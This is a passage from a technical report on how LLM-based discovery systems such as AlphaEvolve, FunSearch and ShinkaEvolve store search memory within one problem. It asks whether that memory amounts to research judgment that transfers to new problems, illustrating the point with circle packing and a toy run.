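# Search memory within one problem and research judgment across problems in automated discovery systems

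## What it means to learn from one problem or from many

A discovery system uses a language model to search for better solutions to a problem. The model proposes a solution, usually as code, and a separate, fixed program called the evaluator checks and scores it. The system uses the results to build the model's next prompt, and the cycle repeats, often thousands of times. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve and its predecessor, FunSearch, are the best-known systems of this kind.

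This report calls each proposed solution a candidate. A run is one complete search on one problem, from the starting solution until the budget runs out. The scaffold is the ordinary code around the model that builds the prompts, runs the candidates and manages the store of results. In an evolutionary system, which makes new candidates by altering earlier good ones, that store is called the program database. If it also links each candidate to the one it came from, it forms a search tree. Within-problem memory is everything the system keeps from earlier attempts on its current problem.

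A researcher who has worked through ten problems usually handles the eleventh better, and it would be useful if discovery systems did too. Cross-problem learning is a change to a system's stored text, procedure or model that comes from earlier problems and that the system uses on a new one. The question is whether strong accumulation on one problem is any evidence of cross-problem learning.

### Packing 26 circles

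Take a square with sides of length 1 and place 26 circles in it, of any sizes, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A candidate fixes a centre (xᵢ, yᵢ) and a radius rᵢ for every circle. It is valid if every circle lies inside the square,

rᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ and rᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ,

and no two circles overlap,

(xᵢ − xⱼ)² + (yᵢ − yⱼ)² ≥ (rᵢ + rⱼ)².

The score is r₁ + r₂ + … + r₂₆.

The usual starting program, which *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) reprints, is crude. It puts eight circles in a ring around the middle and 16 more in an outer ring, then gives each circle the largest radius that fits inside the square. Wherever two circles overlap, it shrinks both by the same factor until they just touch.

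*LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026) describes about the smallest loop that can work on such a problem, written in roughly 400 lines of Python. The prompt contains the problem, the full code of the current best program, a scoreboard, and the last 12 ideas with their outcomes. The model returns one new idea and a complete replacement program. The scaffold runs that program for at most 120 seconds per packing task. A verifier that shares no code with the program then checks borders and overlaps with zero tolerance and adds up the radii itself. If the total score rises, the new program replaces the current best. Otherwise the scaffold discards the program but records the idea and its outcome.

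*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes a "search mode" in which the model writes a program that spends, say, 100 seconds searching for good arrangements instead of listing coordinates. One slow call to the model then starts a low-compute search through millions of arrangements.

Suppose the circle run ends with a very good packing, and the system gets a new problem. The problem could be similar, such as placing 11 points inside a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them has the largest possible area. (This is a version of the Heilbronn problem, which Georgiev and colleagues also gave to AlphaEvolve.) Or it could be very different, such as speeding up a GPU kernel, a small program that does one calculation on a graphics processor. The kernel's score is the inverse of its running time, or zero if its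 output is wrong.

The score in the circle run climbed over thousands of attempts, but that alone is weak evidence that the system was learning to do research. A system that keeps its best candidate has a best score that cannot fall, so even random guessing would produce a curve that never falls. The curve also doesn't show what would be useful on the 11 points. There is some reason to infer learning from the climb, because people get better at research by seeing many experiments succeed and fail, and a machine can see far more of them than any person, an advantage that the essay *You Can't Skip Exploration* also lists.

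### Four things a run can leave behind

The obvious thing left over is the solution, either the 26 centres and radii or the program that produces them. It is useful on the new problem if it scores better there than the usual starting program, perhaps after some adapting. That is quite likely for 27 circles, doubtful for the 11 points, and out of the question for the kernel. Georgiev and colleagues extend the idea with a "generalizer mode", in which the goal is a program that works for any number n of objects, scored over a range of n. Such a program applies to more cases, but it is still a solution to a particular problem, though a broader one.

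The model can also gain technical know-how, meaning tools and code patterns. During the circle run, it may discover that once the centres are fixed, finding the best radii is a linear program, a standard type of problem that off-the-shelf software solves exactly. (The distances dᵢⱼ between centres are then constants, so the no-overlap rule rᵢ + rⱼ ≤ dᵢⱼ is linear.) It may also learn which optimisation routine tends to crash, or how small a safety margin keeps rounding errors from making a packing invalid. Know-how is useful if the new run reaches a valid candidate sooner or loses fewer attempts to broken code. Some of the optimisation code would suit the 11 points, but the linear program wouldn't, because points have no radii.

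A search procedure allocates attempts by setting how many different lines to pursue at once, when to move from broad exploration to refinement, and when to give up. Sander's loop, for example, stops if the last four iterations produced no new champion or if their total gain was below 0.01. A person wrote that rule, but a system with a record of its own shrinking gains could arrive at a similar one. Comparing the learned procedure with the default on a new problem, using the same model and the same number of attempts, would test whether it helps there. Even a procedure may need adapting first, since a threshold of 0.01 in summed radii has no meaning for a kernel.

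Research judgment, which many researchers call taste, is the ability to tell, before running the experiments, which problems, ideas and experiments are worth the resources. It can go wrong through negative transfer, in which experience from earlier problems makes the result on a new one worse. For example, *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (2026) reprints a prompt for the circle problem with the hint that circle packings often follow hexagonal patterns in their densest regions. Suppose a system had learned this for itself and then arranged the 11 points in a patch of hexagonal lattice. The score in that problem is the area of the smallest triangle formed by any three points. The system would score zero, because the lattice has many straight rows and three points in a row form a triangle of area zero.

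Avoiding that trap takes a little geometry and hardly any judgment. Deciding whether to try symmetric arrangements first is harder. Symmetry leaves far fewer coordinates to search, but it may rule out the best arrangement, and the same prompt includes a warning that perfect symmetry may be wrong for the circles. Judgment from the circle run would count as useful if it helped the system make decisions like this one better than it otherwise would have, with each decision recorded before any score came in.

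Each of these tests compares how a system performs with how it would have performed otherwise, so each needs a baseline. One can compare a persistent run, in which the system attempts a new problem with what it kept from earlier ones, with a reset run, in which the same system attempts the same problem without that material. The new problem should be held out, meaning that it played no part in anything the system learned from. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) sets up paired runs of this kind and points out that a session that continues across problems mixes several possible sources of improvement, including the transcript of earlier work, reused code, familiarity with the procedure and scientific insight. A better result in the persistent run therefore doesn't show which of these sources caused the improvement. That may not matter to someone who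 only wants faster kernels, but it matters to someone deciding whether to let the system choose its own experiments.

### The decisions that make up research judgment

In *My Research Process*, Neel Nanda, who studies how neural networks work internally, defines research taste in terms of the decisions in a project that have no obvious way to find the right answer. He argues that taste is mostly learned. For a discovery system, the important decisions of this kind are which problem to take, which idea to try first, what result to expect, and when to stop. *TastyBench*, a proposal for measuring taste in language models, separates "strategic" taste, which is choosing a problem, from "tactical" taste, which is choosing how to approach it.

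In the circle run, a person chose the problem, wrote the description and the starting program, and usually supplied the evaluator as well. This can be most of the intellectual work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, reports that subject experts spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring rules that would steer it towards valid solutions. Trehan and Chopra (2026) write in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* that most science requires choosing a direction before there is a reliable objective to score. The system gets no practice at making that choice in the circle run, however long the run lasts.

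A search on one problem contains a lot of practice at tactical decisions, because each proposal is a choice about which idea to try next. But a loop that collects only code keeps no record of what result the model predicted. Prompting for a predicted score with every candidate would take almost no extra effort, and would let someone check later whether the predictions had improved.

Evidence from human researchers suggests that any judgment the system acquired about circles might not transfer well, at least to distant problems. Nanda thinks that taste often translates poorly from other fields and can bring counterproductive habits with it. *You Can't Skip Exploration* is a little more hopeful. It treats taste as a learned feel for the value of information and holds that some general principles of exploration, such as open-mindedness and planning for novelty, partly carry over. The sense of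 which experiments will be informative in a domain comes only from experience in that domain. If machines resemble people here, the circle run might yield some feel for packing problems, perhaps for neighbouring geometry, and almost none for kernels. Machines may differ from people, which is one reason to test whether their judgment transfers.

Researchers also disagree about what good judgment should achieve. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential long-term impact, and uses citations as the signal. That definition suits the choice of a research topic but is of little help within a run, where the problem is already fixed. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines the experimental part of taste by efficiency, so that a researcher who reaches an expert's score with half the experimental computing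 time has twice the taste.

### Why the price of an experiment matters

On this economic view, judgment is worth roughly as much as the experiments it saves, which varies greatly between problems. Suppose one idea in 100 works and the tries are independent. The chance of at least one success in n tries is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 10 percent for ten tries. A researcher with better judgment, whose ideas work two times in 100, has about an 18 percent chance. With 1,000 tries, both chances are above 99.99 percent. The better researcher still succeeds sooner, but few people will notice the difference if each try takes seconds.

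Testing a circle packing takes little computing power, whereas an experiment that trains a large model to test one idea takes a great deal. For *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), the research organisation Forethought interviewed five researchers from leading AI companies and concluded that computing power for experiments would probably hold back progress even if thinking became abundant. Correct predictions would be valuable under those conditions because, as Jaffe and Sherburn note, a researcher who can already predict an experiment's outcome needn't run it and can use the computing power where the outcome is uncertain.

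Steady improvement during a run is not enough to show that a system has learned research judgment. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), recommends the system for domains where people can measure progress clearly and systematically. When measurement is also quick, a run can make thousands of attempts and keep improving for a long time with very little judgment. The system may still acquire some. A fast evaluator removes much of the pressure to choose well and makes poor choices hard to see, but some pressure remains because model calls cost money and, for some problems, good ideas are so rare that even thousands of attempts are few.

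### Where experience can sit

Chase (2026), in *Continual learning for AI agents*, a post on the blog of the software company LangChain, names three layers where a system can store what it learns: the context (the prompt and files), the harness (the scaffold) and the model (the weights).

Prompts and files hold experience as text or code that a person can read, correct and delete. Examples include Sander's list of the last 12 ideas and memory cards, which are short written lessons stored with their source and the conditions under which they held.

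The scaffold stores experience as changes to its code, such as a new rule for choosing which earlier candidates to show the model. These changes affect every later run that uses the scaffold, whatever the problem.

The weights are the numbers inside the model that determine its output, and changing them requires more training. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as the best programs from earlier runs, and gradually adjusts the weights to make similar output more likely. Reinforcement learning requires a way to score attempts but no supplied correct answers. The model produces its own attempts, each attempt earns a reward such as the evaluator's score, and training makes the kinds of attempts that earned high rewards more likely.

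Each place to store a lesson has drawbacks. Text takes up room in the prompt, and the model may ignore or misapply it. Weights take up no room in the prompt, but they are harder to update. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) explains that adding something new to them requires retraining, which is expensive and tends to erase older memories. It is also much harder to find out what lesson the weights now contain.

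AlphaEvolve and similar systems keep the model's weights frozen during a run. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) compare such a model to a student who can never internalise the new ideas behind an assignment, because better prompts leave the model itself unchanged. Their method does train the weights during the run, but they state that the goal is to solve one problem rather than to generalise to others, and that the trained model is only a means to a single good solution. So neither a change in the weights nor a longer prompt proves that a system has learned across problems.

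A solution, a piece of know-how, a procedure or a judgment can be stored in any of these places. The trick for rounding errors could be a line in a notes file, a function in the scaffold, or a tendency in the weights. The location affects what carries over when the run ends. Files about circles normally stay with the circle problem unless someone copies them to another, a change to the scaffold carries over by default, and new weights carry over only if the next run loads them.

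If a system does better on its fifth problem than on its first, part of the improvement may come from what the people writing its prompts have learned. Georgiev and colleagues report that they got better at prompting AlphaEvolve the more they tried, and that it always did much better when an expert on the problem used it.

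## Tracing what a discovery system stores while it works on one problem

Papers on discovery systems use "memory" and "experience" for very different things, from a list of programs to a long conversation. A reader can find out what a particular system has kept by following one candidate through its loop and checking what the scaffold records about it, which later step reads that record, and what deletes it.

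### The common loop

Most discovery systems run some version of the same loop. Let Hₜ be the store after t attempts, d the description of the problem, and θ the model's weights. One attempt has five steps:

1. The scaffold draws a past solution sₜ, called the parent, and some context cₜ from Hₜ.
2. The model proposes an action aₜ ~ π_θ(a | d, sₜ, cₜ), usually an edit to the parent's code.
3. The scaffold applies the action, which gives a new solution s′ₜ.
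4. The evaluator returns a score rₜ = E(s′ₜ).
5. The scaffold appends the result: Hₜ₊₁ = Hₜ ∪ {(sₜ, aₜ, s′ₜ, rₜ)}.

Google DeepMind prints nearly the same loop for AlphaEvolve, as six lines of code, in its white paper on the system.

The weights θ have no subscript t because the model doesn't change between attempts. If its proposals get better, the cause has to be the parent, the context or luck. The model also never receives all of H at once. A store may hold 10,000 programs while the prompt contains two. *ExpEvolve* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates the history hₜ, which is every program and score so far, from the memory mₜ = Φ(hₜ), where Φ is the rule that turns the history into something the system can use. In Sander's circle-packing loop, for example, Φ keeps one program and a short record of ideas and scores.

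Step 5 is an idealisation. Many systems save only part of the tuple, and most delete some of what they saved.

### A toy run of six attempts

The run below is an illustration with invented scores. The problem is to pack 26 circles. The scaffold keeps a database of the three best valid programs and a log with one line per attempt (parent, edit, new program, score). Each prompt contains a parent, one other program from the database, and the last two lines of the log. The starting program s₀ places the circles in rings and scores 0.96.

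| Attempt | Parent and edit | Result | Database afterwards | What the model sees next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s₀: find the radii with a linear program | s₁, 1.70 | s₀, s₁ | s₁ and s₀; log line 1 |
| 2 | s₁: put the centres in hexagonal rows | s₂, 2.40 | s₀, s₁, s₂ | s₂ and s₀; log lines 1–2 |
| 3 | s₂: move the centres with an optimiser | s₃ crashes | s₀, s₁, s₂ | s₂ and s₁; log lines 2–3 |
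| 4 | s₂: same optimiser, with limits on the centres | s₄, 2.58 | s₁, s₂, s₄ | s₁ and s₄; log lines 3–4 |
| 5 | s₁: random centres, then the optimiser from s₄ | s₅, 2.55 | s₂, s₄, s₅ | s₄ and s₅; log lines 4–5 |
| 6 | s₄: restart from several random arrangements | s₆, 2.62 | s₄, s₅, s₆ | s₆ and s₄; log lines 5–6 |

By the end, the database no longer contains s₀, s₁ or s₂, although s₆ descends from all three. The log still has a line about the crash in attempt 3, but the prompt for attempt 6 no longer included it. The code of s₄ still contains the fix, but not the reason for it.

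The linear program produced the largest single gain, 0.74, but only the first log line shows this. Every program in the final database uses a linear program, so no one could tell from the database alone whether using one helped. Even with the full log, it is difficult to divide the credit among edits that build on each other. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) studies this problem.

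### FunSearch and its islands

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues introduced FunSearch in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (*Nature*, online December 2023, print January 2024). A person writes a program skeleton and marks one function in it for the model to rewrite. The model writes only this function, which is perhaps 10 or 20 lines long. In several of the problems, the function gives each possible vector a priority. The skeleton then goes through the vectors in order of priority and adds each one to a set unless doing so would break the problem's rules.

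FunSearch divides its program database into ten islands, which are populations that develop separately. To build a prompt, the scaffold picks an island at random and groups its programs into clusters that have identical scores on every test input. It then draws two clusters with probability

pᵢ ∝ exp(sᵢ / T), where T = 0.1 × (1 − (n mod 30,000) / 30,000).

Here sᵢ is the cluster's score and n is the number of programs the island has received so far. The scaffold takes one program from each cluster, favoring short ones. At T = 0.1, a cluster that scores 0.1 higher is about 2.7 times as likely to be drawn, and one that scores a full point higher is about 22,000 times as likely. So when the score is the number of vectors in a set, the draw almost always picks the best cluster, and variety has to come from the islands and from the different programs inside a cluster.

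The prompt lists the two functions as versions 0 and 1, with the worse one first. It ends with the header of version 2, and the model writes the rest of that function. The prompt contains no scores, so only the order indicates which function did better.

An evaluator then runs the new function. If it fails on every test input, the scaffold discards it and keeps no record of the failure. Otherwise the function and its scores join the island that supplied the prompt. In the published pseudocode, the database doesn't save which two programs were in the prompt. It therefore keeps only s′ and r from the tuple (s, a, s′, r), and nobody could reconstruct a family tree from the database alone. Every four hours the scaffold wipes the five islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each from the best program of a randomly chosen surviving island.

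Romera-Paredes and colleagues tested the parts of this design by removing them one at a time, on a problem from combinatorics. The goal was to find a complete "symmetric admissible set" of 3,003 vectors, each with 15 entries, ten of them nonzero. Such sets help mathematicians build large cap sets, which are sets of vectors with no three in a line. The researchers ran each version of the system five times, with about 2.5 million programs per run.

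The full system found the complete set in two runs out of five. A version with one program per prompt found it once. Three other versions never found it. One always used the initial prompt, one had a single island, and one had no skeleton. Judging by average scores, the skeleton and the reuse of earlier programs mattered most. This is good evidence that within-problem memory helps on this problem. The evidence that two programs per prompt work better than one is much weaker, since two successes against one could easily be chance, although the single-program version also did worse on cap sets in eight dimensions.

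The team also replaced the language model with handwritten random edits to the code. Those runs did clearly worse and stalled even after more than 50 million programs, but they still did better than the team expected. Evidently, selection and a good skeleton can produce some progress even when the edits are random.

People carried one lesson from one FunSearch problem to the next. FunSearch had found a complete admissible set for a smaller case, in which each vector has 12 entries, seven of them nonzero. When the researchers read the winning function, they noticed that it treated the coordinates in four groups of three. They checked the set and found that it stayed the same when they rotated the entries within a group. They then rewrote the skeleton to search only for sets with this symmetry, and that search produced the 3,003 vectors in a case where the unrestricted search had failed. The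 code that pointed to the symmetry was already in the first database, but FunSearch had no step for finding such patterns.

### AlphaEvolve's program database

AlphaEvolve works on whole files of code rather than single functions, and it needs only thousands of model samples, whereas FunSearch used millions. A person marks which blocks of code in the starting program may change.

The action is normally a diff, a list of edits that each give the exact code to replace and the text to replace it with. For very short programs, the model can return the full code instead. A diff shows anyone tracing a run exactly what changed. In the example that Google DeepMind prints, the model also gives reasons for its edits, such as that a larger network will learn more complex features. But according to the white paper, the database attaches scores and outputs to each program. A builder who wants the reasons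 later should make sure that the scaffold saves them.

Evaluation can run in stages. The person supplies tests of increasing difficulty, and a candidate reaches the harder ones only if it did well enough on the easier ones. This saves a lot of computing time when a full evaluation is long, and Google DeepMind considers about 100 compute-hours per candidate feasible. Two programs in the store may therefore have scores from different tests, so one should check that the tests match before comparing the scores.

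Google DeepMind says only that its database algorithm is inspired by a combination of MAP-Elites and island populations. MAP-Elites keeps the best program of each kind instead of the best programs overall. Someone first chooses a few measurable features. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The scaffold divides each feature into equal bins to form a grid, and a new program enters its cell if the cell is empty or the new program beats the one already there.

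With two features and ten bins each, the grid has 100 cells. A long program that scores 2.40 can stay in the database next to a short one that scores 2.60. In a plain list of the 100 best programs, slight variations on the leader would soon push the long program out. A weakness of the grid is that someone has to choose the features in advance. Two programs with completely different ideas but the same length and complexity compete for one cell, and the system deletes the lower-scoring one.

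Islands add a second kind of protection by keeping separate populations. Good programs move between islands only occasionally, so a strong early idea can't take over all of them at once. OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, combines a MAP-Elites archive with several islands. At each step it samples a parent and several reference programs from one island and prompts the model to modify the parent.

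AlphaEvolve can also keep a separate database of prompts. The model suggests instructions and context for its own later prompts, which evolve alongside the programs. These suggestions are the closest thing in AlphaEvolve's store to a procedure in words, since an instruction about how to search might make sense on another problem.

On many of the mathematical problems, the system stores the best construction as well as the programs. Each candidate program searches for a fixed time, starting from the best construction that the previous best program found. Google DeepMind reports that early programs in such a run tended to be good at making large improvements to a crude construction, and later ones at fine-tuning. Someone who saves only the last program may find that it does poorly on a new problem, because evolution selected it for improving constructions that were nearly finished.

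Google DeepMind's own ablations cover two problems: fast matrix multiplication, and the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one. On both, performance dropped clearly when the system gave the model the same initial program every time, and also when the prompt had no problem-specific context. On matrix multiplication, results were also worse, on average over three runs, when the researchers switched off the evolving prompts, used only a small model, or let only one function change. The drop with a fixed initial program shows that the store matters here too. But that test removes the whole store at once, so it can't show whether the model uses the store to learn what works or simply benefits from a better program to edit.

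### Search trees in machine learning agents

Agents that do machine learning engineering often keep a search tree. A well-known example is AIDE, which Zhengyao Jiang and colleagues published in 2025. Each node of its tree is a complete script with its score or error message. The model can draft a script from scratch, debug one that crashed, or improve one that works.

The scaffold chooses among these by fixed rules. It first requests several drafts, then selects either a crashed script to debug or the best working script to improve. Each improvement should make a single change, so that the difference in score can be used to judge that change. The scaffold gives the model a summary of earlier attempts because the full tree would soon be too long.

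Yutaro Yamada and colleagues at Sakana AI use a similar tree in The AI Scientist-v2 (2025), a system that goes from an idea to a written paper. Each node holds the experiment plan, the code, any error, the measurements, the plots, and comments on the plots from a model that can read images. The search has four stages: a first working version, tuning, the main experiments, and ablations. At the end of each stage, the system selects the best node and starts the next stage from it.

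Such trees save failures and parent links, both of which FunSearch's database lacks, so it is much easier to find out how a result came about. They can also support more actions than drafting, debugging and improving. OpenRSI, a system that Chen and colleagues use in one of their experiments, adds a "crossover" step. But a tree records only what happened to scripts for one task, and someone would have to work out what that implies for other tasks.

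### Summaries, factors and conversations

Some newer systems store more than programs and scores. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, describe an open-source system with a fixed-size archive, islands, and several additional records. One is the number of children each program has had. The weight of program i in the draw for the next parent is

wᵢ = σ(λ(Fᵢ − F_median)) × 1 / (1 + Nᵢ),

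where Fᵢ is its score, Nᵢ its number of children, λ a constant, and σ a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A program with four children is therefore one-fifth as likely to become a parent as an equally good program with none.

ShinkaEvolve also compares the code of each new proposal with the programs on the same island. If the similarity exceeds a threshold such as 0.95, a language model judges whether the proposal is really different, and the scaffold can reject it before evaluating it. The system also records an estimate of how much each of several language models tends to improve the programs it edits, and the scaffold uses these estimates to choose which model to call next. The system stores what it learns here as numbers that only the scaffold uses.

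The store also includes text from a language model, which regularly summarises recent programs, identifies strategies that seem to work, and writes recommendations that the scaffold adds to later prompts. Lange and colleagues report that ShinkaEvolve needed no more than 150 evaluations to beat AlphaEvolve's packing of the 26 circles. Their ablations support the parent selection rule, the choice among models, and especially the filter for near-copies, but they did not measure the effect of the written summaries separately.

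Chen and colleagues added ShinkaEvolve-style summaries to a simple baseline, SCS, and tested it on four mathematical problems with 200 evaluations per run. Each SCS prompt contains the task and three earlier programs drawn at random. The summaries helped early in the search, but then progress slowed. Their own system, ExpEvolve, kept improving for longer.

ExpEvolve stores "idea factors", which are named properties that a program either has or lacks, such as "refines the result with a linear program", or that take one of a few values. The system looks for pairs of programs with a large difference in score that its current factors don't explain. A language model reads both programs and suggests properties that might account for the difference, and another call labels every program in the archive for those properties. The system keeps a factor only if at least five programs fall on each side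 of the comparison and their average scores differ enough. It can then instruct the model to add or remove that property in a new program, and it tracks how well such instructions work compared with random exploration in the same generation.

A simple calculation shows why this should save evaluations. Suppose a program consists of ten yes-or-no design choices, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible programs. If the programs' scores are unrelated, finding the best program requires trying them all. If each choice adds a fixed amount to the score and there is no noise, 11 trials are enough, one for a baseline and one to test each choice. Chen and colleagues prove a general version with noise, in which the number of evaluations grows with the number of relevant properties and only logarithmically with the number of programs. Real design choices interact, so the actual saving will usually be smaller.

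They also prove a limit that applies to any kind of store. Suppose that every program so far has either both hexagonal rows and a linear program, or neither. Evaluating more such programs can never show which of the two raised the score. This is common in evolutionary search, because the population converges on its best members and their shared features stop varying. When the best score stops improving, ExpEvolve therefore tells the model to avoid the ideas that the top programs share. The limit also affects transfer. A system that credited the hexagonal rows would apply the wrong lesson to the problem of the 11 points in a triangle, where a hexagonal lattice scores zero.

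ExpEvolve did better than SCS in most of its comparisons on 11 mathematical problems. On the circle problem, it averaged 2.635, against 2.617 for SCS, when both split the budget into 20 generations. ShinkaEvolve averaged 2.582 in these tests, well below its published result, but Chen and colleagues ran it with different models, so these scores shouldn't be used to rank the stores. ExpEvolve also differs from the version with summaries in several ways besides the form of its memory, so the comparison shows that progress stalled with summaries alone, but not that text is the wrong format.

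The factors put 79 to 99 percent of pairs of archived programs in the right order. Because the factors came from the same archive, this figure measures how well they explain past results, not how well they predict new ones.

AgenticEvolve assigns one language model agent to each island for the whole run and keeps a record of the agent's work in its conversation. The agent edits a program, runs its own experiments and submits candidates for scoring. When the conversation gets too long, the agent summarises it, including failed approaches, findings and its current plan, and continues from the summary. A separate archive holds the code, result and description of every submission, including failures, and the agent can open any of them. Every so often, the scaffold lists the best programs from the two neighbouring islands, and the agent decides whether to use them.

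One run on online bin packing shows what such a conversation can contain. In this problem, items arrive one at a time and the program must choose a bin for each. The usual rule, Best Fit, picks the bin with the least space left. Before submitting anything, the agent simulated 400 sequences and found that 58 percent of the wasted space was in bins with less than 20 units left, too little for any item. It then estimated how much space a bin with L units left would finally waste, and wrote a rule that placed each item where it reduced this expected waste the most. The first submission cut the excess over a theoretical minimum number of bins from 6.55 to 5.39 percent. The program database would contain only the resulting rule and a table of numbers, without the finding in the conversation that explains them.

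Peng and colleagues also ran the system without experiments, keeping the same conversation and archive. Its results did not differ significantly from OpenEvolve's with any of three models on either of two tasks. With experiments, the average results were better in every case. With only five runs per condition, the study could have missed a modest effect of the longer record of scores, but the large gains came from letting the agent collect new information.

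### What a new problem starts with

The published procedures are fairly clear that a new run starts from an almost empty store. FunSearch's launch function creates a new database with empty islands and adds only the program in the user's specification. ShinkaEvolve and AgenticEvolve give every island the same initial program, and AgenticEvolve opens each conversation with a description of the task. ExpEvolve starts with an empty memory of factors. AlphaEvolve usually starts from a naive program, according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*.

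Designers have no technical need to start this way. Chen and colleagues tested OpenRSI by continuing from a saved history of 20 attempts, though on the same task. Starting from existing work can also narrow the search. When Lange and colleagues started ShinkaEvolve from another agent's strong solutions to ten programming contests, it improved them by about 2.3 percent on average but often stayed close to the original algorithm. Starting a new problem with the best solution to an old one could have the same effect, and the old algorithm might not suit the new problem.

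The model weights stay frozen in all these systems. FunSearch's pseudocode samples from the model but contains no training step. ShinkaEvolve calls commercial models through their providers and uses its records to choose which one to call. Google DeepMind describes training AlphaEvolve's gains into the next generation of base models as a natural next step, so the system did not include it. The method of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, by contrast, trains the weights during a run. The rules of the scaffold normally stay fixed too, although EvoX (2026) evolves its search strategy along with the solutions.

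The solution outlasts the run, and sometimes it is useful well beyond the examples that produced it. ShinkaEvolve evolved a scaffold for answering mathematics competition questions from 2024, and the scaffold also improved scores on the 2023 and 2025 questions and with other language models. AlphaEvolve found a rule for dividing up matrix multiplications that made the kernels used to train Google's Gemini models 23 percent faster on average, and half of the matrix shapes in that project were used only for testing. These results show that the solutions generalise, but they don't show whether either system would search any better on its next problem, because the next run would begin without the record of how the system found them.

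In the table, "lost" means that a run on a new problem does not load the item, even if the files stay on disk.

| What the system stores | Where | What reads it | Lost when the run ends? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored programs | All the systems above | The scaffold, which puts a few in each prompt | Yes, except the best program, which goes to the user |
| Links from parent to child | AIDE, AI Scientist-v2, ShinkaEvolve | The scaffold, when it chooses what to extend | Yes |
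| Failed attempts | AIDE, AI Scientist-v2, AgenticEvolve | The model, when it debugs or looks through the archive | Yes |
| Evolved instructions for prompts | AlphaEvolve | The model | Yes |
| Statistics on which model to call | ShinkaEvolve | The scaffold only | Yes |
| Written summaries of recent programs | ShinkaEvolve | The model | Yes |
| Idea factors and their track record | ExpEvolve | The scaffold and the model | Yes, although the run returns the factors with the best program |
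| Conversation, including experiments | AgenticEvolve | The agent on that island | Yes, and summaries replace older parts during the run |
| Model weights | Outside the store | The model runs on them | No, but the run has not changed them |

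## Finding out what produced the gains in a run

In the toy run above, the best score rose from 0.96 to 2.62. The log shows which edit came before each rise, but an edit can raise the score for several reasons. It may add a new idea to the program, or only tune its constants. It may be the lucky one among many tries. It may work only on the evaluator's particular tests. Or it may follow a hint that a person put in the prompt before the run began. The reason matters for the next problem, where a new idea might be useful again but a constant tuned for 26 circles probably won't be.

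If the scaffold has saved the programs and prompts, someone can check each explanation.

| Possible source of the gain | Check | Result that points to this source |
|---|---|---|
| More tries | Spend the same budget on independent samples from the same model and prompt | The samples do about as well |
| Parameter tuning | Take an earlier program and tune only its numbers | It comes close to the run's final score |
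| Fitting the evaluator | Score the successive best programs on tests the run never used | These scores don't rise |
| People's earlier choices | Repeat the run without the hints, or with the problem formulated differently | The result changes a lot |
| New structure | Remove the new part, then tune both versions | The version with the new part stays ahead |

### Which edits raise the score

Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues collected data for such checks in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (May 2026). Their dataset, EvoTrace, contains 121 runs, each of 100 iterations, from four frameworks: OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve, EvoX and GEPA. In GEPA, a language model writes down lessons that guide later edits. Six of the 16 tasks are mathematical problems such as circle packing, and ten come from programming contests. EvoTrace includes the full code, parent, prompt and evaluator output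 for each of 10,672 programs. With these records and a companion package, EvoReplay, researchers can return to any point in a run and repeat a step, retune a program or try a different model.

The researchers sorted the edits into nine types. An architectural change replaces a core part of the program with a different approach, composition adds a part next to the existing ones, local refinement adjusts a routine without changing its role, and pruning removes something. Hyperparameter tuning changes only numbers. Efficiency edits make the same computation faster, bug fixes correct mistakes, and refactoring reorganises code without changing what it does. External dependency edits add or remove an outside software library. A language model labelled all the edits and gave two-thirds of them more than one label. A person also labelled 200 edits without seeing the model's labels, and the two sets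 matched exactly for 74.5 percent of those edits.

Tuning was the most common type of edit, but other types were more likely to raise the score. The odds of raising the score were 3.58 times as high for edits that changed an external dependency as for other edits. The ratio was 1.61 for efficiency edits and 1.55 for architectural changes. The figure for dependencies is the least reliable, because it comes from only 104 edits and because this was the only label on which the person and the model agreed poorly. These edits also tend to do several things at once. In one example, the model added two optimisation libraries, JAX and Optax, and rewrote the whole method to use them. Its ability to use them presumably came from its training, not from the run.

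In the median run, about 30 percent of the added lines were identical to lines that the same lineage had deleted, usually about five iterations before. In one run on the Heilbronn problem, the model replaced a cooling rate of 0.99992 with 0.99988, restored the old value a few iterations later, then deleted and restored it again. Some of this repetition is harmless, since the count includes comments and whitespace. But the share grew over the course of 118 of the 121 runs, whereas one would expect it to shrink if the systems were learning from their discarded attempts. The deleted lines were already in the records, so a scaffold could list a parent's recent deletions in the prompt, which is one of the remedies that Pelleriti and colleagues suggest.

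The line of descent from the starting program to the final best one was also short, with a median of six steps on the mathematical problems and four on the contest problems, out of 100 iterations. Most programs were therefore not ancestors of the best one. Counting only ancestors understates how much the systems used their stored programs, because a program that isn't the parent can still influence the model as an example in the prompt.

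### Repeating a breakthrough

A new best program might depend on one lucky sample. To test this, Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 moments when a run had reached a new best score and gave a model the saved prompt from each one ten more times. The model almost always produced a working program, but almost never the same one. The new programs recovered a median 0.76 of the original score.

The researchers conclude that the gain is broadly reproducible even though the program isn't. That seems too strong, because 0.76 is a fraction of the whole score and not of the improvement. In the toy run, attempt 6 raised the best score from 2.58 to 2.62. A replay with 0.76 of that score would get 1.99, far below the program it started from. A better measure would be

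(replay − parent) / (original − parent),

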